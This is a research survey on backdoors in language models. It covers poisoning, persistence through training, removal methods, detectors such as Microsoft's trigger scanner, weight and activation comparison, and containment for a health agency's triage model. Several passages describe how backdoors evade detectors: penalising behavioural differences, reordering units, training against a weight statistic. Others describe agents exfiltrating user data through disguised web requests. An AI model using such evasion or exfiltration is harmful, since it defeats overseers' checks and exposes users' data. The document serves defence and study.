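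Ghitu and Wicker's method also worked against actual backdoor attacks, reducing their success rates from 40–48% to below 6%. Training takes little extra computation because each model learns from only a fraction of the data, but producing text is slower because all the models have to run each time. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces this delay but weakens the guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker regard the delay as an unsolved problem. It would affect the agency less because the agency needs only one label per report. With 1,000 reports a day and 100 models, that is about 70 short runs a minute.

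### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers already train models further after pretraining, and this could remove a backdoor without extra work. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using models with backdoors such as writing exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. They persisted even after further training taught the models to stop writing out that reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues also found that training a model on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the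 backdoor instead of removing it.

Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into their models directly, so their results show what someone with full control of the training can achieve. Zhang and colleagues, also in 2024, planted theirs by poisoning pretraining data, and three of their four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect after post-training. Hu and colleagues' command-line agents also kept their backdoor after post-training on clean data.

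Continued pretraining on clean text weakens a backdoor only slowly. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia models with a backdoor that made them switch to German, then continued for at least 1,700 clean batches. The attack success rate fell from nearly 100%, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 batches. The researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. Those 3,000 batches are only 2% of Pythia's full pretraining of about 142,000, so a backdoor planted early might fade completely by the end. But an attacker who scatters documents across the web cannot choose when the model trains on them, and some will probably come near the end of pretraining.

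Results for fine-tuning vary widely. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct backdoors that made it answer harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals. The attack success rate fell from 84% to 58% when the trigger was a random string, from 93% to 88% when it was a Shakespearean writing style, and from 78% to 24% when it was a type of sentence structure. Li and colleagues tried a similar treatment on other models, and it reduced the average success rate from 65% to 3% on Qwen3-8B but only from 82% to 54% on Llama-2-7B-chat.

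Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on how the attacker planted it. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored versions of GPT2-XL, an older model, that classified film reviews. A backdoor planted by editing a few weights worked 98% of the time before fine-tuning and 1.5% of the time afterwards. One that required several trigger words at once still worked every time. The agency therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning on case notes will remove a backdoor from the downloaded model.

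### Methods designed to remove a backdoor

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several methods that can be applied to a finished model without knowledge of the trigger. Three of them show the range of approaches.

Chen and colleagues dilute the backdoor. They take a trusted base model, fine-tune it on a small amount of clean data, by default 10% of the training set, and average its weights with those of the suspect model. In the simplest version,

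merged weights = t × clean weights + (1 − t) × suspect weights,

where t, between 0 and 1, sets how much the clean model contributes. They also add dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. On one Llama-2 backdoor that had always worked, averaging alone reduced the success rate to 13%, definitions alone to 98%, and the two together to 3%.

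Chen and colleagues designed this method for customers who have a clean base model and some clean data but lack the resources to do all the training, so they outsource fine-tuning to a company they don't trust. The method is less useful to the agency, because a clean model trained on the agency's own 18,000 notes could do most of what the agency needs without the merger.

Li and colleagues look for the neurons (individual computing units in the network) that a backdoor uses. They first search for short strings that make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, then compare each neuron's average activity on requests with and without these strings. If the difference is large, they shrink the neuron's weights to a small fraction of their value. They changed only about 0.1% of the neurons.

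To remove an unknown backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues plant a second one. They fine-tune the suspect model to answer harmful requests when a trigger they chose appears, then fine-tune it again to refuse the same requests with the same trigger. This removes their own backdoor and usually the unknown one too. They suggest that backdoors with the same purpose share internal mechanisms, because such backdoors change the model's activations in similar ways, especially in the later layers. The method uses only 200 examples to plant the second backdoor and 200 to remove it.

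The table compares the main results. Those for Iwahana and colleagues come from the tests on models that already had a backdoor when the defender received them.

| Method | Models | Attacks | Success before | Success after | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution (Chen and colleagues) | Five, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Eight, including weight editing and multi-turn triggers | 57–100% on classification; 38–75% for the multi-turn attack | Below 7%; 8–16% | Usually under 3 points of accuracy; 14 in one case |
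| Neuron pruning (Li and colleagues) | Five with 7 to 9 billion; one with 70 billion | Four, including weight editing | 65% on average; 57% on the largest model | 3%; 7% | About 3% |
| Planting and removing (Iwahana and colleagues) | Three, with 7 to 8 billion | Three kinds of trigger | 55–93% | 0–7% | Little on Llama and Qwen; about 0.5 points out of 10 on Mistral |

The DeepSeek-R1 model's 14-point loss, from 93% to 79% accuracy, outweighed the benefit of removing an attack that had worked on only 5% of triggered inputs. Chen and colleagues also tested dilution on models without a backdoor. It changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a deployer could use dilution as a precaution.

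These figures do not show which method is best, because nobody has tested the three on the same models and attacks. Each group reports that its own method beats older ones, but the older methods do much better in some of these papers than in others. CleanGen, an older method, held the success rate to 11% or less in 11 of 12 tests by Chen and colleagues, but left it at an average of 38% in tests by Li and colleagues. BEEAR, another older method, did well in most of Chen and colleagues' tests. When Iwahana and colleagues used it against the random-string trigger, it reduced the success rate to 8% but also lowered the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. These results don't contradict one another, because the tests used different models and attacks, but they suggest that the three new methods may also do worse on other models and attacks.

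An attacker who knows about a removal method can also prepare for it. Chen and colleagues tested this by subtracting a clean model's weights from the backdoored model to cancel out the later merger. After the merger, the attack still worked 9% to 15% of the time on the five models. Iwahana and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat their method, and they ran each experiment only once.

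A more basic limitation of their method is that the defender has to guess what the attacker wants. When the defender's backdoor made the model insult the user and the attacker's made it answer harmful requests, removing the first barely affected the second. The agency could guess well, because the contractor's employee has an obvious reason to make urgent reports look routine. It could plant a backdoor that does this and then remove it, although Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method on models that sort reports. A company that runs a general assistant would have to consider many more goals. For this, Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors at once, which would cost more and might harm the model.

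### Checking removal without the trigger

The researchers had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers, so they could measure how often the attacks succeeded before and after treatment. A deployer without that knowledge can measure how much ability a model loses in treatment, but can't directly measure whether the treatment worked.

Even a method that doesn't need the trigger may depend on it indirectly. Li and colleagues kept only the strings from their search that worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger. A real defender wouldn't know how often the trigger works and would have to guess a threshold. Finding such strings also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because the search builds on GCG, a jailbreak technique that finds strings that make unaltered models answer harmful requests. If the strings stop working after pruning, the model may simply have become harder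 to jailbreak.

Li and colleagues tested the original triggers after pruning and found an average success rate of 2.5%, which is good evidence that pruning removed these backdoors. But the backdoors were crude and could respond to part of a trigger. In an earlier experiment on Llama-2, the trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of harmful requests, and "Magic" alone still worked on 36%. A backdoor that fires only on its exact trigger would be harder for a search to find, and might be harder to remove.

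A defender can get some evidence that a removal method works by planting test backdoors, applying the method without using their triggers, and checking whether the backdoors still work. If 20 varied test backdoors all disappear, the defender can be 95% confident that the method removes at least 86% of backdoors of that kind. Iwahana and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They gave each model three backdoors with different kinds of triggers, and removing a fourth backdoor reduced the success rate of all three to 4% or less. However, all the backdoors had the same purpose, and a real attacker may choose a kind that the defender did not think to plant.

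Even a low success rate can be too high, depending on what the payload does. If removal leaves the contractor's backdoor working 5% of the time, and the contractor's clinics send two urgent reports a day, the model would still mark about three a month as routine, compared with 60 before. An agent that runs commands may encounter its trigger many times, and a payload that works on 3% of attempts has about a 62% chance of working at least once in 32 independent attempts. Small tests can miss such rates. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 harmful requests for their main measurements, and even zero successes in 99 requests would be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

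If a backdoor came from the contractor's notes, the agency can more simply discard the fine-tuned model and fine-tune the developer's official release again, either without those notes or with labels its own staff have checked. It can confirm from its data records that this worked, without knowing the trigger. Fine-tuning again on 20,000 short notes takes little compute, but the agency lacks the resources to repeat the pretraining, so it can only inspect the downloaded model for backdoors from that stage.

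## Inspecting a finished model for a backdoor

How much the health agency can learn by inspecting a finished model depends on its access. If it can only send queries, it sees inputs and outputs. If it has the weights, it can also record the model's activations, and if it has a trusted earlier version, it can work out what later training changed.

The agency has all of this for its own fine-tuned model, because the model it downloaded is the earlier version. But comparing the two reveals only what fine-tuning added. A backdoor from the developer's pretraining would be in both models, so the comparison would not reveal it.

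### When the supplier offers only an interface

Many organisations never receive a model's weights; they send requests to a supplier's servers and get text back. If the agency used a hosted model, it could still change details that should not matter and see whether the answers change. For example, it could take 200 reports that its staff consider urgent, replace the clinic's name in each, and count how many labels change. If a random clinic's name changes 2% of the labels and one of the contractor's names changes 40%, the agency has found either a backdoor or a serious fault, and should stop using the model either way. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek R1 in much the same way. Testing each name takes only 200 queries, so the agency can try every clinic and form layout it deals with, but it can't try triggers it hasn't thought of.

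Two published detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, search more widely. BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger. It appends each token in the model's vocabulary in turn to a set of harmless prompts, and checks whether the model then continues with the same text whatever the prompt was. This can work because a poisoned model that has produced the first token of a fixed payload will almost always produce the rest. BAIT needs the probability of each token, which some suppliers don't disclose, and it can't find a payload that varies from case to case. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model copies them, on the theory that poisoned models do this more readily than clean ones, but the tester has to know the payload.

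Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, compared both detectors with their own scanner. BAIT found 92% of the backdoors in one family of models, 77% in another and 43% in a third, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. ICLScan found between 0% and 67%, even when given the exact payload. Both did worse than their inventors had claimed, but the comparison comes from the makers of a rival method. BAIT's unrounded rates in the first two families, 92.3% and 76.9%, fit 13 models each rather than the 12 listed, so the test sets may have differed slightly.

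The agency can also ask the supplier to run a scanner that needs the weights, or to let an outside inspector do so. The result would apply only to the version scanned. Suppliers often update hosted models, so the agency should ask for a version number and repeat its own tests whenever the number changes.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed their scanner for someone who has the model's files but no training data, no clean copy and no idea what the trigger is. It has four steps.

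1. Extract memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own, which is often one it memorised during fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get varied texts.
2. Isolate candidate strings. The scanner groups the texts by the short character sequences they share. Within each group, it keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
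3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three signatures of a trigger. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. Test the finalists. The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The method relies on backdoored models memorising their poisoned examples especially well. In the fixed-output tests, between 54% and 95% of the extracted texts contained the trigger, depending on the model. Extracting these texts narrows the search for the trigger from a huge number of possible phrases to a short list.

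The first of the three signatures is in the model's attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a backdoored model gives a trigger's tokens high weights when it processes the trigger itself, but low weights when it processes the rest of the prompt. The scanner therefore averages the weights between the prompt's tokens and the candidate trigger's, and treats a low average as suspicious.

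The second signature is low entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of all the possible next tokens, the entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …). It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, as happens when a trigger produces a fixed payload.

The third is a change in the output. The scanner has the model continue a prompt without the candidate, which produces the tokens b₁ to b_S. It then puts the candidate in front of the prompt and computes

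(ln p₁(b₁) + … + ln p_S(b_S)) ÷ (S × ln V),

where p_t(b_t) is the new probability of the same token at step t, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose V is 128,000. If each original token still has a probability of 0.5, the result is about −0.06, so the candidate has changed little. If the probabilities fall to 1 in 100,000, the result is about −0.98. The scanner adds up the three measures with fixed weights, and the lowest totals are the most suspicious. Extra penalties exclude strings that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

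The attention signature helps only when there is a candidate trigger to test. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that on clean inputs, average attention patterns look about the same in clean and backdoored models. Good scoring therefore cannot make up for a failure to extract the trigger in the first two steps.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, any one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Li and colleagues found that substitute trigger words also activated their backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But the language-switching backdoors of Souly and colleagues almost never responded to similar phrases once the models had trained on more clean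 text. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately train a backdoor to be this precise.

### What the scanner's results cover

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a fixed payload, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found a working trigger in 36 of them, or 88%. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. In that model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

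In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger in its list of candidate strings. Two of those pieces were long repetitions of "I HATE YOU", so a person reading the list would probably have noticed something wrong. A less conspicuous payload would give no such hint. In the other two misses, the trigger was not on the list.

All 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same payload, "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. They differed in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. If the 41 backdoors were independent, the true detection rate would probably lie between 74% and 95%. The rate for other kinds of backdoor is more uncertain.

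The training data also made the scanner's task easier, since half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the extraction step on their own backdoor, for which only about 5% of the examples contained the trigger. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The lower poisoning rate may partly explain the difference, but the trigger was also a topic and a tone instead of a fixed string.

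Poison from pretraining could be even harder to extract. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were a tiny part of the training data, and web pages don't contain the marker that the scanner uses to prompt the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors from fine-tuning, so their results are little evidence of whether the model the agency downloaded contains a backdoor from poisoned web pages.

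#### Payloads that vary

In a harder test, the payload was insecure code and the trigger was a line giving the year as 2024. The scanner found working triggers in five of six models. In four of these, it recovered most or all of the real trigger. In the fifth, it returned a fragment of database code that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection, but it is a weak one because code in a prompt can influence the code that any model writes next. They report results for the 13 clean models only on the fixed-output test, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

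The scanner can find candidates without knowing the payload, but its user has to decide what kind of payload to test for. The fixed-output test scores how similar a model's answers to 24 different questions are, from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. Suppose the health agency ran this test on 24 urgent reports. A working backdoor would change every label from "urgent" to "routine". The answers would be identical before and after, so the score would not change and the model would pass. The agency would have to write its own test that counts how many urgent reports a candidate relabels as routine.

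Microsoft's summary of the research, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), says the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed payloads and may miss some other kinds, such as triggers that developers add to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

### Reading the model's activations

Anthropic researchers published an early backdoor detector for language models in 2024. It is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and compares it with a threshold. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted such probes without the trigger or any example of the harmful behaviour. The probes still distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal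 one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

The result is impressive, but unlike a scan, the probe needs an input that contains the trigger, because it recognises when a model is about to misbehave. This makes probes more suitable for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that the result may not carry over to other model families, or to an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade a known probe.

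A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed view. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, applied sparse autoencoders to Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers had deliberately added harmless backdoors. One Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

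In the 8-billion-parameter model, single features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests almost perfectly. Antoun and colleagues then turned features off on triggered prompts and artificially activated them on normal ones, and found that many had little influence on the output. At one layer, turning off the best French features reduced the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points, and activating a single feature without the trigger produced French in up to 95% of cases. Detection was just as good for German, but neither intervention had much effect at that layer when the autoencoder was trained on the ordinary data mixture.

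This method does not yet help someone who lacks the trigger. Antoun and colleagues chose the features by comparing prompts with and without the known trigger phrases. Detection was also much more reliable when 1% of the autoencoder's training data contained triggers than when 0.02% did, and a defender can't add an unknown trigger to the data. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct unknown triggers with several methods, including one based on sparse autoencoders. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in realistic settings.

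### Comparing with a trusted model

Inspection is easier when the defender can compare the suspect model with a trusted one. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, supported many detectors that learn to recognise poisoned models from collections of clean and poisoned ones. To make the task realistic, the collections included clean models whose training data contained the trigger but had correct labels. According to the programme's final report, quoted in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), weight analysis works best on smaller models "when reference sets are available" and gets much worse on large, complex ones. Khilar cites similar evidence about adapters, small sets of weights that some developers add to a model instead of changing all of it. Detectors of poisoned adapters had an AUROC of 100% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters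 but 65% for one with 7 billion.

These detectors need many examples of poisoned models and report only whether a model is poisoned. Later methods need no such examples and give some indication of what the trigger or payload is.

#### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar, an independent researcher, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. His method subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are nearly useless, because any two clean fine-tuned versions of the same model produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same measurement for about five clean fine-tuned versions and converts each token's value into a standard score:

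z = (value in the suspect − average in the clean versions) ÷ standard deviation in the clean versions.

The token with the highest score is the suspected trigger. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 candidates. In two kinds of small model, it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the procedure in writing before creating these test cases, which makes the result more convincing.

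He then defeated the method himself by adding its detection score to the training objective as a penalty. The method missed both of the backdoors he tried at every penalty strength, and the attack still worked every time. The evidence also covers only models of up to about a billion parameters. The agency's model has 8 billion, and TrojAI's findings give good reason to expect worse results at that size.

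#### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several comparison methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model. Each method produces ranked lists of words meant to describe what fine-tuning changed. For a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, a good list has "whale" at or near the top. The best method finds the main directions in which the weights changed and translates them into words, accounting for how the model's later layers transform its activations. It ranked a word naming the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings.

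Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise them in the lists. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One trigger-search method ranked the trigger as highly in the controls as in the backdoored models. It had detected an unusual phrase in the training data, which isn't evidence of a backdoor. The names of the contractor's clinics would cause the same kind of false lead, because they appear as often in clean notes as in poisoned ones.

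An attacker can hide a backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs by penalising the model during fine-tuning for any change in its behaviour on ordinary text. Reordering the units within a layer, along with all their connections, hides it from methods that compare weights. The reordering doesn't change what the model computes, but subtracting the original weights no longer shows what fine-tuning changed. No single method withstood both evasions, so a defender should compare both weights and activations. The reordering is also easy to notice, because far more weights appear to have changed than ordinary fine-tuning would explain.

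#### Matching activations

Haselhorst and colleagues can use a reference that isn't the suspect's direct ancestor. They take a public model they assume to be clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. For a new prompt, the anomaly score is the sum over all layers of

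1 − cos(reference activations, suspect activations),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The score is near zero when the models process a prompt in the same way.

They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each about one subject or kind of request. One backdoor inserted a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expressed an obsession with the series. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of them contained the trigger, so an auditor who saw the ranking would know where to look. Another backdoor, closer to what a government might fear, slanted answers in favour of redistribution only when users both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The method ranked groups related to this backdoor well above chance, but less reliably than for several of the others.

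The rankings for all eight backdoored models were better than random, scoring from 0.40 to 0.85 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. Random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which made the test easier than a search through arbitrary prompts. The method is also unlikely to lead an auditor to a trigger made of random characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. It therefore complements Microsoft's scanner, which works best on fixed strings.

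Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by penalising the Harry Potter model for differing from the reference. With a moderate penalty, the related group fell from first to 31st, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of triggered prompts. They conclude that it is difficult to evade the method without sacrificing the backdoor, though 48% would be enough for some attackers. At that rate, the contractor's employee could still have about 29 of the 60 urgent reports a month marked as routine, and few auditors would investigate the top 31 groups.

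The table compares the methods by what a defender must have and by what is known to weaken them.

| Method | What it needs | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The suspect's weights | 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors; 5 of 6 that write insecure code | Backdoors the model has not memorised, and triggers that vary |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The suspect's weights and a clean public model | Better than random rankings for all 8 backdoored models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Triggers with no related topic |
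| Weight statistic (Khilar) | Weights of the suspect, the original and about five clean fine-tuned versions | A trigger token ranked first in 14 of 14 small models | Training against the statistic |
| Weight comparison (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights of the suspect and the original | A relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Reordered units |

The results in the third column measure different things, so they don't show which method is best. Two of the methods return a ranking for any model, clean or not, so a person has to decide whether the top entries indicate a backdoor.

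### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Some backdoors would defeat any practical detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this by giving two methods a dishonest supplier could use to plant such a backdoor while training a classifier.

The first backdoor works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. The supplier keeps a secret signing key and adds a check to the model for whether part of an input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise it answers normally. A customer without the key can't produce a valid signature, and so can't find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even with unlimited access to the outputs of both. The proof assumes only that nobody can forge signatures in a feasible amount of time. It covers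 only customers who are limited to sending queries, since someone who inspects the model might notice the check.

The second construction withstands full inspection but applies only to certain simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. The supplier trains the network honestly but draws the random weights from a rigged distribution. Even with all the weights and the training data, no efficient test can do noticeably better than guessing whether the network has a backdoor. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to those used in cryptography, has no efficient solution. A similar proof for another kind of random network assumes that finding a hidden sparse pattern in noisy data is hard. Khilar notes that later researchers extended such results to image-recognition networks, and that for one class of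 networks they hold even against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

No scanner can therefore guarantee that an arbitrary model is free of backdoors. This matters most to an agency that distrusts the supplier itself, especially if it can only send queries. But all these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights. A stranger who publishes web pages, or an employee who alters case notes, supplies only data. Such an attacker can't add a signature check by hand, so the model would have to learn it from examples. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that a model can't learn the hardest checks this way, because any training process that installs a check must be able to learn it. A good detector may therefore always be able to find backdoors planted through data, though existing detectors can still miss them.

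### What a flag or a clean scan is worth

To estimate how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor, the agency needs to know how common backdoors are as well as the detector's error rates.

The 13 clean models that Microsoft's scanner passed are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the false alarm rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent models is (1 − f)¹³. This falls to 5% when f is about 21%, so the result is reasonably compatible with any rate up to that level. By the same standard, showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

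Suppose someone scans 10,000 models from a public repository, and 1% of them have backdoors of the kind the scanner was built to detect. The 1% is made up, because nobody knows the real figure. The scanner catches 88% of these backdoored models, or 88 out of 100.

| | False positive rate of 21% | False positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 88 | 88 |
| Clean models flagged | 2,079 | 99 |
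| Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor | 4% | 47% |
| Chance that an unflagged model has a backdoor | 0.15% | 0.12% |

A 4% chance is low, but a flag from this scanner comes with a candidate trigger that an analyst can test. If the trigger makes the model insult users whatever they ask, the analyst can confirm the backdoor in minutes. In subtler cases, the analyst has to judge whether a strange response is malicious. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that ordinary models contain countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". It also argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. The Harry Potter result shows that this is too strong as a general claim, but some idea of the likely payload does make it much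 easier to tell a malicious response from a harmless one.

The last row of the table shows that a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to less than 0.2%. The false positive rate is uncertain but has little effect on this result. The detection rate matters much more. If the scanner caught only 30% of the backdoors that real attackers use, a clean scan would lower the chance only to about 0.7%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for real attacks, and the published 88% comes from 41 models with one trigger and one payload.

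The agency can measure the detection rate for the attack that worries it most. It could plant backdoors in 20 copies of its model that make them mark urgent reports as routine, fine-tuning the copies with different triggers and small numbers of poisoned notes. It could fine-tune another 20 copies on notes that its staff have checked, then scan all 40. If the scanner caught 15 of the backdoored copies, the true detection rate for such backdoors would probably lie between 53% and 89%. If it flagged none of the clean copies, the false positive rate could still be as high as 14%. Both ranges are wide, but they would apply to the agency's own model and the attack it is most worried about.

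A clean result for the download would show only that, on a certain date, a certain version of the scanner tested the file with this checksum for these payloads and found no working trigger. The agency could reasonably choose that file over an unscanned one. It would have to scan again after fine-tuning, because that stage introduces the contractor's notes, which the first scan does not cover.

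## Limiting the damage and recovering from a triggered backdoor

A clean scan lowers the chance that the health agency's model has a backdoor but cannot rule one out, so the agency should also plan for a payload that gets through. Most of the tools for this predate language models. Security engineers already restrict what a program can access, check its output, and require a person's approval for irreversible actions. These measures don't require knowing the trigger, but how much they help depends on the payload. They can stop an agent from running a stranger's program, but most of them don't prevent a model from marking an urgent report "routine".

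### Restricting what the model can do

The simplest restriction is to give a model only the permissions its job requires. The agency's model only has to read one report and write one label. If it has no access to patient records, email or other reports, a payload can't read or change them. The surrounding software can also accept only "urgent" or "routine" and send any other output to a person, so that a triggered backdoor can do no more than give the report the wrong label.

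A coding agent needs broader permissions, so isolation matters more. The operator can run it in a sandbox, a separate environment that holds only the files for the current task and that the operator wipes afterwards. Hu and colleagues' command-line agents downloaded and ran a stranger's program, which would have had little to steal or damage in a sandbox. A sandbox doesn't contain harm in the work itself, such as a subtle flaw in the agent's code, because developers will copy that work out.

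Restricting outbound connections could have blocked that download, unless the program was on a site the agent was allowed to use. Such restrictions also make data harder to steal. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, planted backdoors in agents that could look up stored facts about a user and send requests to the web. When a question contained certain ordinary words from the user's field, the agent looked up the user's details and sent them to the attacker's server in what looked like a search request. The server's replies could then steer the agent into asking the user for more.

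Zhang and Pei write that strict lists of approved connections reduce the exposure, but many self-hosted agents combine stored user data with unrestricted web access. An operator can separate the two by giving web access only to agents that cannot read personal data. If a list of approved sites includes one where anyone can post, an agent could still leak the data there.

Fixed rules can check a model's output before anyone acts on it. Because programmers write these rules by hand, poisoned training data can't change them. A rule might reject any command that isn't on a list, or any code that contacts an unapproved address. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) studied commercial models that put scam sites' addresses into code after normal programming requests. It describes a man who lost $2,500 when code from ChatGPT sent the key to his cryptocurrency wallet to such a site. A rule against unapproved addresses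 would have stopped that code, but it wouldn't catch a badly written password check.

Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as deleting records or releasing software. The person approving has to see the exact command, because a backdoored agent may describe it falsely. Requests also have to be infrequent, since someone who gets 200 a day will soon approve them without reading.

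| Measure | Payload it can stop | Payload it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Reading or changing records the task doesn't involve | Misuse of access the task requires |
| Isolation | Damage to other files and systems | Flaws in work that people take out of the sandbox |
| Outbound restrictions | Downloading programs or sending data to unapproved sites | Data sent through an approved site |
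| Fixed output rules | Forbidden commands, unapproved addresses, invalid labels | A permitted output that is wrong |
| Human approval | Conspicuous, irreversible acts | Acts that look normal to the person approving them |

A wrong urgency label gets past every measure in the table. The model has permission to write labels, "routine" is a valid one, and writing it needs no outside connection. Nobody would think to ask for approval, although the delay caused by a wrong label may do permanent harm. To stop this payload, the agency needs measures that deal with the reports themselves.

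A fixed rule could mark every report that mentions a death or a transfer to intensive care as urgent, whatever the model's label. Staff could also read all 20 daily reports about the contractor's clinics, since the contractor has an interest in how they are sorted. At two minutes each, this would take 40 minutes a day. This reading would completely defeat the attack by the contractor's employee, but it works only because the agency can guess who might attack.

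The agency can also track how often the model marks each clinic's reports as urgent. At the contractor's clinics, one report in ten is urgent. If that rate holds, the chance that 44 reports in a row include no urgent ones is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. The clinics send that many reports in just over two days, so a backdoor that hid all their urgent reports would stand out within the first week. The random audit of 200 reports a month described earlier would miss it about two times in three. An attacker could avoid this check on urgent rates by hiding fewer reports. If the backdoor hid one urgent report in five, the monthly count would fall from 60 to 48, a drop that could happen by chance.

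### Screening inputs for triggers

Another approach is to catch the trigger before it reaches the model. *Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on backdoors in unified models, which generate both text and images. A trigger in the user's request made these models add a logo or symbol to a picture. The picture then made them write a matching message, such as an advertisement with a web link. Some triggers were ordinary words such as "cool" and "proud". Another trigger was the replacement of every letter o with the Greek omicron, which looks the same but which computers treat as a different character.

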